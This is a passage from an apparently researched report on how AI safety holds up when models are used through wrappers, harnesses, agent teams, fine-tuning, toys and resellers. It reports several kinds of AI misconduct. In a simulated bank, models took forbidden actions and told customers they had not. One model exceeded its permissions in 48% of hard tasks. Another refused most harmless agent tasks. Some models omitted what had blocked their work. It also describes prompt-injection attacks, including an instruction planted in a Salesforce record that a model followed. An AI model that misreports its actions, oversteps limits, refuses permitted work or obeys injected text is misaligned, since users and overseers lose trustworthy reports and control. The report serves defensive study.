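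Outside testers have also broken products that did well in tests the provider arranged. Anthropic hired a company to test auto mode in Claude Code, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a new attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

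If the 720 runs had been independent, a result of zero would have meant, with 95% confidence, that the true rate for such attacks was below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario tend to give similar results, so it is safer to count the 72 scenarios instead, which raises the limit to about 4%. That limit applies only to attacks resembling the 72. Rehberger arranged the files so that the agent would run the attacker's code while solving the problem in its ordinary way, so the model had no harmful or suspicious instruction to refuse.

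*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, tests longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken. PromptArmor looks for attacks that work, so its success rates are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

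The review of Fable 5.1 nevertheless concludes that users can in practice assume their agents won't fall for an injection, though it warns that this could change at any time. That assumption may be reasonable for someone no skilled attacker has targeted, but it is much less safe for a company whose agent reads messages from the public and has access to valuable data, because Rehberger needed only one method that the earlier testers had not tried.

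### How a low rate adds up

An attacker who can send one email can usually send many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

At Fable 5.1's browser rate of 2.64%, a single attempt is very likely to fail. The chance of at least one success is about 23% after 10 attempts (1 − 0.9736¹⁰), 50% after 26, and 93% after 100.

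The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one will work. This is often untrue, because some attacks fail every time against a particular agent. For Opus 4.6, at 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of 86% after 10 attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200. The formula can also underestimate the success rate when an attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt.

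An attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim can send the same email to many people. If the 2.64% rate applied, the attack would succeed against an average of about 26 in every 1,000 agents that read the email. The average would be the same even if the successes were clustered, for example because everyone using one version of a product was vulnerable and nobody else was.

### Whether the protection reaches other companies' products

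Providers report these rates for their own models, often in their own products, but many people use the same models through another company's integration. Resistance learned in training should carry over to some extent because it is part of the model's weights. Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agents, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to the review of Fable 5.1, that model also did well on the external benchmark without any protections specific to prompt injection.

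However, that training can help more in some settings than in others. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one coding environment, but when the same weights were tested operating a screen, nearly one in five attacks succeeded on the first attempt. If resistance varies this much between two of Anthropic's own tests, a good score in Anthropic's browser is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another company's sales software.

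The security company Reco connected Claude Fable 5 to an agent in Salesforce, which businesses use to manage their customers, and planted an instruction in a customer record. The system prompt told the model to treat the contents of records as data and never to follow instructions in them. The model followed the planted instruction anyway and looked up another company's deals, which were unrelated to the user's request. In June, Digital Applied (2026) had reported that adaptive attacks on Fable 5 succeeded only 0.41% of the time in Anthropic's coding test, with 200 attempts per scenario. Reco's single case can't establish a rate, but it shows that neither the model's training nor an explicit rule in the system prompt prevented the attack in that product.

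Auto mode stopped the remaining attacks in the browser test, so a developer who uses Fable 5.1 without it would have to build or buy an equivalent safeguard. Microsoft uses several layers of defence in its own products, including a filter called Prompt Shields and spotlighting, a technique that separates outside text from the rest of the prompt. EchoLeak got past an earlier set of Microsoft's defences, so a developer who copies such a system would also have to keep testing and updating it.

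A test could separate the two effects directly by running the same attacks on the same model in the provider's product and in several outside integrations, with the additional safeguards on and off. None of the rates above come from such a test, so they can't show how much of the recent improvement reaches people who use other companies' products.

Filters are also hard to build well. Kao and colleagues tested 12 defences based on rules and six based on language models against the instructions hidden in their README files. None detected the attacks reliably without raising too many false alarms.

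Confirmation prompts are easier for a developer to add, but they depend on the user reading them. Kao and colleagues studied the same kind of attack with 15 participants, none of whom detected it. With so few participants, the true detection rate could be as high as about 18%. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome also worked in the mode that asks the user before acting, so even a provider's own confirmation prompts can fail.

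## Experiments on whether safety training survives a wrapper

Besides resistance to injection, providers train refusals and other habits into their models. To test whether these carry over to other companies' products, researchers keep the model fixed, vary the software around it and measure how the model's behavior changes.

A company that builds on someone else's model can write its own system prompt, often with a persona, and put the model in a harness that lets it act. With some models, it can also train the weights further on its own examples. Its product usually lacks some of the safeguards on the provider's own site. Most of the controlled experiments concern harnesses. Much of the evidence on missing safeguards comes from products that misbehaved, where several of these changes happened at once.

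### Instructions in a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with 13 tools for actions such as refunding a fee or blocking a card. A manual set out the bank's rules, which Huyut based on EU law. Four open-weight models, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each handled 156 customer cases in five different harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A program checked which actions each model took and what it told the customer.

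In half the cases, the system prompt said that the bank would evaluate the assistant on customer satisfaction and sales, and the customer was in a hurry and threatened to leave. Forbidden actions or messages occurred in 9.7% of these cases and 8.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). The pressure was mild, and the rules were clear. Huyut mentions another study that found larger effects when procurement agents faced financial incentives and pressure from managers.

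A system prompt can also improve a model's conduct. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Another company's coding tool would need similar instructions to get the same benefit.

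### The same bank with five harnesses

Huyut's harnesses differed in what the model saw and who checked its actions. In the pipeline, the bank's software ran the routine checks first and gave the model a complete case file. In the other four, the model called one tool at a time. The table shows how often the models handled a case correctly, meaning they broke no rule and did everything the rules required. It includes the model that varied most and the one that varied least.

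| Harness | All four models | Qwen3.8-flash-next | DeepSeek-v4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 90.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Tools, with the full manual in the prompt | 88.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Tools, with a manual the model had to search | 87.3% | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Tools, with a long customer history added | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Tools, with a reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% | 89.7% |

Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when it had a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search the manual. A bank that chose a model based on one of these tests could therefore choose badly if its product used the other setup. The evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is suggestive, since the formal test fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

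The reviewer was a second copy of the same model, which approved or blocked each action and message. It cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the assistant refuse more legitimate requests, though it used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It did not help when both copies made the same mistake. For example, the models often miscounted the days in the 14-day period for withdrawing from a loan, and they got 66.7% of those cases right with or without a reviewer.

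In 26% of violations, the model took a forbidden action and told the customer that it had not. Two language models identified these cases, with a human check. Anyone who read only the conversation would have concluded that the model had refused. This is a particular problem for people who use wrappers, because they see the model's message but can rarely see the record of its actions.

The experiment mostly tested whether models obeyed a company's rules. Safety training is supposed to make models refuse some requests even without such a rule, and testing that requires a different experiment.

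### Refusals in chat and in agents

AgentHarm, a benchmark published in 2024, tests agents on openly malicious tasks. Leading models complied more often than expected, even without jailbreaks. Refusals learned in chat may therefore not fully carry over once a model has tools.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested the same models with and without a harness. They took five harnesses that other researchers had built for scientific work and ran each with four GPT models. They made each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times and counted a request as a failure if at least one answer was harmful. The table gives the results for plain, undisguised requests. The changes are in percentage points, compared with the same model alone.

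| Model | Smallest result among the harnesses | Largest result | Average | Harnesses that raised harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | +70 | +22.4 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | +46 | +12.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 | +18 | +3.6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 of 5 |

On its own, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1 of the 50 requests. It gave harmful answers to 36 in one harness, and to 10 and 12 in two others. The weights were the same each time, so testing only the bare model would have missed most of the harmful answers. A difference of one request, or two percentage points, means little.

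GPT-6-Luna's refusals held up in every harness, which could mean newer training transfers better. But the two Luna models belong to a different line from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so the study can't separate the effect of a newer generation from other differences. A low score can also come from a harness that breaks down before it produces an answer. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to provide lasting protection as models improve.

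The study has two other weaknesses. Copies of GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether they would have worked. The researchers also did not establish which part of a harness weakened the refusals. It could have been the instructions, the tools, the extra context or the repeated calls to the model.

A small test of Claude Haiku 4.5 points the other way. *Enmo Safety* (2026) tested the model with and without an external safety harness on 25 items from each of several benchmarks. The model carried out none of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, with or without the harness. Without it, the model also refused 77.8% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, but none of the harmless questions in a chat benchmark. The two sets of harmless items are not equivalent, but the result suggests that a model can become too cautious when it moves from chat to agent work.

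The safety harness made little difference. On three chat benchmarks, the bare model refused every harmful request, but it gave harmful answers in 1.3% of cases with the first version of the harness and 2.7% with the final version. The benchmarks had so few items that these differences could be due to chance, but they are still a reason to test a protective layer before assuming it works.

### Harnesses that change the question

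*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared harnesses on a much larger scale, with six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly through an API and through three harnesses, which Gringras calls scaffolds.

Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference. One was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other had several agents work on the question. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one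 extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Some of that loss may come from how the test worked. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The copies of the model then replied as if the question were open-ended, and a final step had to turn their replies into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same questions with or without options changed safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. If a commercial product splits up requests in a similar way, a warning or restriction might not reach the copy of the model it applies to.

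The effects behind this average also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras calculates that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure is small partly because two of the scaffolds had almost no effect and partly because the third raised some models' scores and lowered others', so it is a poor guide to any one product.

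The results from Gringras and from Lee and colleagues are compatible because Gringras tested general-purpose scaffolds with questions about everyday faults, while Lee and colleagues tested specialised scientific products with dangerous requests. A developer whose product resembles a plain ReAct loop has some reason to be confident about bias or truthfulness, but not about requests for dangerous chemistry.

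Two harnesses with similar average scores can behave differently in individual cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran the same models in two harnesses on 570 cases and measured whether the agent succeeded at the task. For Qwen, the totals differed by only 16 cases, but the outcome differed between harnesses in 134. The agent succeeded in 75 of these only with Qwen's own harness and in 59 only with Inspect, a general testing harness. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed on a second run in the same harness. The study concerns competence more than refusals, but an average safety score could hide similar differences between individual cases.

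### Teams of agents

Some products divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a programmer agent. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times.

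In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the patients provided, so the agents had to decide how much to prioritize safety over cost.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the result of one task from the other, or from how the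 model behaved alone.

Every agent in the team had the same safety training as the single agent, but each kept to its own part of the job. As a result, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, or to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for the news recommender. The model that labelled the behaviours was required to have evidence from the transcripts, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have made the link look stronger than it was.

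Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

Srinivasan and colleagues also gave agents ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, whether the instructions were neutral or put business first. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team made its proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Another Claude model graded the proposals, and every agent in the study was a Claude model, so teams built on other companies' models might behave differently.

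### Further training by the customer

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a system prompt or a harness. Some providers let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples, and anyone with enough computing power can do the same with an open-weight model. Safety training is also stored in the weights, so training on new examples can damage it even if the customer doesn't intend that.

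In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on common, harmless datasets and found that the models then complied with harmful requests more often. An ordinary business might do similar fine-tuning when it trains a model on its own customer service records.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The intention implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

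Few businesses would train a model on deliberately flawed code, so the first result is the better guide to ordinary use. Both experiments used models that providers have since replaced, and the effect could be larger or smaller in current models. If the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can still screen requests and monitor the account. Customers who run an open-weight model have only the safeguards they add themselves.

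### AI toys

The manufacturer of an AI toy gives a model a character and a voice, often connects it through an API, and sells the toy for use by children. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys that included Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's technology. According to NPR (2025), the bear gave details about finding and lighting matches, and talked in depth about sexual matters when researchers prompted it.

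OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules after PIRG published its findings. It told Fox Business, for *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that the rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that it monitors and enforces them. FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily stopped selling all its products for a safety audit. AFP later found the bear on FoloToy's website at the same price of $99, now running on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The toy was therefore back on sale without OpenAI's model, that model's safety training or OpenAI's monitoring.

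PIRG's tests are weak evidence of why Kumma answered as it did. PIRG was testing a product, so it had no need to ask the same model the same questions on OpenAI's own site. The persona, the length of the conversations or a missing protection for young users could each have contributed. The answer about matches might have been unremarkable if an adult had asked. If nothing in the model's input shows that the user is a small child, the toy's maker has to supply that information and set suitable limits.

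PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, talked explicitly about sex and described where in a home to look for knives or other dangerous objects. Their filters worked less well as the conversations went on. Seven toys are too few to establish a failure rate for the whole market. But the weakening over time is important because experiments with short conversations would miss it. Huyut's cases lasted two turns, and the plain requests in Lee and colleagues' study lasted one.

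A protection can also survive in an unsuitable form. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for someone in a self-harm crisis. Such messages are a common safeguard in chatbots for adults, so the toy may have applied a real safeguard in the wrong place. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so parents have no manufacturer to complain to.

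### Models without the provider's safeguards

OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks, without production safeguards, and recorded whether they went beyond what they had permission to do. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much the safeguards would have helped. The result suggests that an outside developer would have needed equivalent protections much more with Sol than with Astra. Despite Astra's better result, OpenAI was deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour more widely.

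The difference between an API and a consumer site led to a public dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a study of how seven AI services answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

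McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said that part of the study had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the web and found them similar.

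Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had tested two Claude models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. A developer who uses the API decides whether to give the model a search tool. Without one, the model must rely on what it learned in training, which could lead to mistakes like an outdated registration deadline. However, IFPG's announcement doesn't give the settings it used for Claude, and Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been missing.

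IFPG's reply addresses the right question, because IFPG compared the two routes directly. But the comparison was internal, and Bot Mutiny gives no figures for it, so readers can't tell how many questions it covered or how similar the answers were. A convincing test would put the same questions to the same Claude model through both routes on the same day, with search on and off.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in early 2024 in which none of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, although OpenAI had promised to direct voters there. Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) includes a caution that answers obtained through APIs do not exactly match what people see on the web. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise on its own site while apps built on its model did not direct voters to CanIVote.org.

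NPR also ran its own test with five chatbots, including Claude. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts all except Gemini produced lists that fitted the imaginary voter's views. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve such answers. Bot Mutiny describes that change as one to Claude.ai, so a wrapper's developer would have to write a similar instruction.

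Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register. Those figures exclude people who reached Claude through another company's app. Who was right about the API matters less for them. If IFPG is right, Claude gave similarly unreliable answers everywhere. If Anthropic is right, Claude.ai was better than the study suggested, but an app built on the same API without its own safeguards could have been wrong about as often as the study found.

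### Which protections carry over

The table assumes that the product uses the advertised model. The audits of shadow APIs showed that a safety score obtained through a reseller may belong to a different model.

| Change | Persists | Weakens | Vanishes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or persona | Safety training in the weights; the provider's screening of API requests | Possibly the model's judgement, if the instructions put business first or hide that the user is a child | The system prompt from the provider's own app | Moderate for business instructions; weak for personas, because the toy tests had no comparison with the bare model |
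| Harness or team of agents | Refusals of plain harmful requests in the newest GPT model tested | Refusals in older models; obedience to rules; attention to the safety of the whole result | A single agent's responsibility for the result, unless the developer assigns it | Strong that the effect exists; weak as a forecast for an untested product |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | Screening and account monitoring, if the model stays on the provider's servers | Refusals, and sometimes conduct on unrelated subjects | The provider's oversight, if the customer runs an open-weight model | Strong for older models; uncertain for current ones |
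| Loss of provider-side safeguards | Safety training | Monitoring of individual users, because the provider sees the developer's account | Age checks, referrals to official sources and default instructions that exist only on the provider's site | Strong on which safeguards can be missing; weak on how much harm their absence causes |

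## Technical checks and rules that could bring intermediaries under control

Anyone who runs an agent through a router can add checks on their own computer, without help from the provider or the router's operator. They are the easiest protection to adopt, but the easiest for a dishonest operator to get around.

### Checks on the user's computer

Liu and colleagues tested three such checks, and Crosley reports the results from their full paper. The first, a gate, blocks any command that downloads from a website or installs a software package unless that site or package is on an approved list. The second, anomaly screening, scores each tool call for suspicious features. The third logs every request and response.

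| Check | Plain injections caught | Swapped packages caught | Injections behind a trigger caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Log | None | None | None | None |

The gate's false alarms all came from legitimate download sites missing from its allowlist. In a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, for example by using a site already on the allowlist. The researchers call the gate "a coarse but useful filter".

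Anomaly screening would interrupt people often. An agent that made 200 harmless tool calls in a day would set off about 13 false alarms. In tests that limited false alarms to 1%, the screening caught only 43.5% of plain injections and almost no swapped packages.

After an attack, the log can show which sessions and passwords passed through the router, but it can't block anything. Each entry takes up only about 1.26 kilobytes.

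The researchers' own scripts generated both the attacks and the harmless commands, so the rates may not hold for real traffic. Results were less encouraging when Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, altered model-written code so that it still worked but contained a security weakness. The best content detector caught 30% of these changes in one set of programming tasks and 9% in another. Such edits look much more ordinary than a command to download something from an unknown site.

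All three checks examine only what the router delivers, so they can't compare a tool call with the one the model produced.

### Signed responses

A digital signature from the provider would make that comparison possible. Email already has such a system, DKIM, which lets the receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

Luo and colleagues' version, sign-c, works as follows. The provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. When the model answers, software on the provider's side takes the tool calls and puts them in a standard form, so that harmless changes such as extra spaces don't matter. It then computes a hash, a short string that changes if the content changes. It does the same for the request, and signs this record:

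*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, *c* is the set of tool calls, κ puts each into standard form and *H* computes the hash.

The router passes on the response and the signature. A small program on the user's computer recomputes the record from what it sent and received, then checks it against the signature using the public key. The harness runs the tool calls only if the check passes. If the router had replaced a command, *H*(κ(*c*)) would be different, and the router couldn't sign a new record without the private key. The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old signed command.

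A router could delete the signature and make it appear that the provider never sends one. The user's program therefore has to be set up in advance to expect a signature, and it must get the public key from somewhere the router doesn't control. It can fetch the key directly from the provider's website, or the key can come with the program.

Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, one of the two templates behind most of the free routers that Liu and colleagues tested. Sign-c rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. It added a median delay of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took 17.8 seconds to answer. However, the test covered only simple reformatting, such as changes in spacing and the order of fields. Many routers also convert one provider's format into another's, which might cause sign-c to reject genuine responses.

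A signature can't stop a router from stealing secrets, because the router reads the request before the provider has anything to sign, and copying a password doesn't change the response. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer of encryption that hides the message but leaves the model's name readable, so the router can still forward the request. That layer also needs software on the provider's side.

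A signature would not prevent prompt injection either. If a model follows instructions in a hostile email, the resulting tool call still comes from the model, so the signature is valid. A signature also can't stop a browser extension from changing the page after the check. Sign-c doesn't cover ordinary prose, so on its own it would protect an agent's commands but not the tenant's answer about the lease.

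### Whether any provider signs its responses

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and Crosley repeated the finding in October after reading the full paper. In August, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), a proposed internet standard, still described model responses as arriving with no verifiable origin.

Some smaller services do provide signatures. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* says that every API response carries a signature covering the model's name, the prompt and the output. This signature proves only that EigenLabs named that model, although EigenLabs says it proves the model is authentic. A company could run a cheaper model and sign a false name. Phala's *verify signature* describes signed receipts from a gateway, which vary in how much they establish about the company running the model.

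Existing cryptography is sufficient for signing model outputs. In *sign your outputs*, meawoppl (2026) argues that every major lab could start signing immediately, and *AEX* (2026), another signing design, describes the remaining work as engineering and standardisation.

A discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Feature request*, shows what might be keeping providers from signing responses. A developer asked OpenAI to sign its responses so that people could prove a text came from the company. A critic replied that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some belonging to other companies, and that a secret key would not be safe on all of them. The developer proposed keeping the key in a separate signing service. The critic also asked how signing would make OpenAI more money, and the developer could only suggest that it would open up new uses.

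Signing might even work against a provider's interests, because customers of an unauthorised reseller could use the signature to confirm that they were getting the real model, which would make such resale more attractive.

### Routers in sealed hardware

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router that needs no help from the provider. The part that handles messages runs inside an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change.

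In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave and signs a statement containing it. A program on the user's computer sends the request only if the hash matches code the user has already approved. The enclave then decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to one of a fixed set of addresses and returns the answer unchanged. The operator still chooses the account and bills the customer, but sees only details such as token counts and timing.

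AEGIS would prevent both altered commands and copied passwords. In the researchers' tests, each kind of attack worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS also stopped the operator from switching the model named in the request.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same router without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds, which could matter to someone sending many large images.

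Users would still have to trust several things:

- **The code.** Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is honest, so someone has to read it. The sensitive part is only 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten faults, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.
- **The hardware.** Researchers have broken other enclaves before, and AEGIS assumes that nobody breaks this one.
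- **What the operator can still observe.** The sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces remain visible, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns.
- **The next company in the chain.** One of the three services that the researchers connected to was OpenRouter, which would still receive the request as plain text.

An operator who wants to read or change traffic has no reason to install AEGIS. It would protect people only if they refused to use routers without it, and many customers of cheap resellers have few alternatives. AEGIS also rules out converting between formats, which is one of the reasons people use routers.

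Routers that choose the model pose a further problem. *VeriRouter* (2026) lets such a router prove that it made and carried out the choice properly, without revealing its private data. The proof adds 4.08 seconds if the router chooses a model for every turn, but only 0.11 seconds if it chooses once per session.

### What providers require of developers

Providers also control intermediaries through their terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers who use its API and to the people who use those developers' products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*.

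Anthropic permits wrappers and has authorised resellers. It forbids anyone else to resell or proxy Claude, including services that send requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them. In February it had already clarified its consumer terms on logging in through outside agents such as OpenClaw, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*.

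The regional rules cover ownership as well as location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by companies based in places such as China.

Some of the policy's strictest requirements concern advice. If the housing-advice app tells a tenant what to do about a particular rent increase, Anthropic counts this as a high-risk legal recommendation. A qualified person must review the advice before the tenant receives it, and the app must disclose that it used AI. It does not have to name the model or Anthropic, so a tenant who received bad advice might not know which provider to complain to.

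Anthropic can't easily tell whether developers obey this rule, because it sees the request and the answer but not the review, which would take place in the developer's office. The rule does give Anthropic grounds to act if a breach comes to light, as OpenAI did when it suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear.

### What providers can detect

Providers can detect some forbidden resale from their own records, for example when an account has far more traffic than one person could produce. Resellers make this harder by spreading customers across many accounts.

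The security company Team Cymru looked for these relays from outside. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data, and the count later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). About 87% of the first group ran sub2api, the other template common among the free routers in Liu and colleagues' study. That study's 428 routers were therefore a small sample of the market.

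Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected providers, who can block them. But the relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Operators can also buy new addresses and accounts to replace those they lose. The sub2api project's page lists seven sponsors that sell residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from ordinary homes, and two that sell accounts for AI services.

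Traffic patterns can also mislead. Seventeen relays sent 58 times as much data to Anthropic's API as they received. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. But coding agents also produce lopsided traffic, because they often resend the whole conversation with each request and get back a short tool call. Team Cymru couldn't read the messages, so it couldn't tell which explanation was right.

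Anthropic has been closing accounts and, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, has expanded its detection systems after reports that companies including ByteDance had accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs. The article doesn't establish how many accounts Anthropic closed or how many came back under other names.

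Some writers want governments to step in. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) describe a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models, including Claude and ChatGPT, through accounts registered abroad. They argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue such resellers. Breaking a provider's terms is normally a contract matter, so a prosecution would need something more, such as fraud. Team Cymru suspects some of the accounts on sale came from stolen credentials, which would be a stronger basis for a case.

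### Store rules and directories

Browser stores' rules matter more than AI providers' terms for controlling extensions that copy chats, because an extension's developer may have no contract with the provider. The Chrome Web Store forbids developers from selling users' data to data brokers or advertising platforms. It allows an extension to collect browsing activity only for a feature that users can see and that the store page describes prominently.

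This rule prohibits most of the data collection described in the case reports, but enforcement depends on Google noticing violations, and several of the offending extensions carried its "Featured" badge. The exception for visible features also gives developers a reason to add such features, as a researcher accused BiScience of doing.

Providers have more power over their own plugin directories because they can refuse or remove entries. Anthropic's policy includes extra guidelines for software listed in its directories. But users can also install skills and MCP servers from GitHub or a community registry, where similar guidelines apply only if the site adopts them.

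### Who is legally responsible for a wrapper

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a wrapper between the company that trains the model and the developer who builds on it. The company that trains a general-purpose model must document it and explain its abilities and limits to developers who use it. A developer who puts that model into a product and sells the product under its own name, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", is legally responsible for the product as an AI system.

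The developer must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Heavier duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. An app that advises tenants would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act's category for legal work concerns courts and the settlement of disputes. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the Act on this point.

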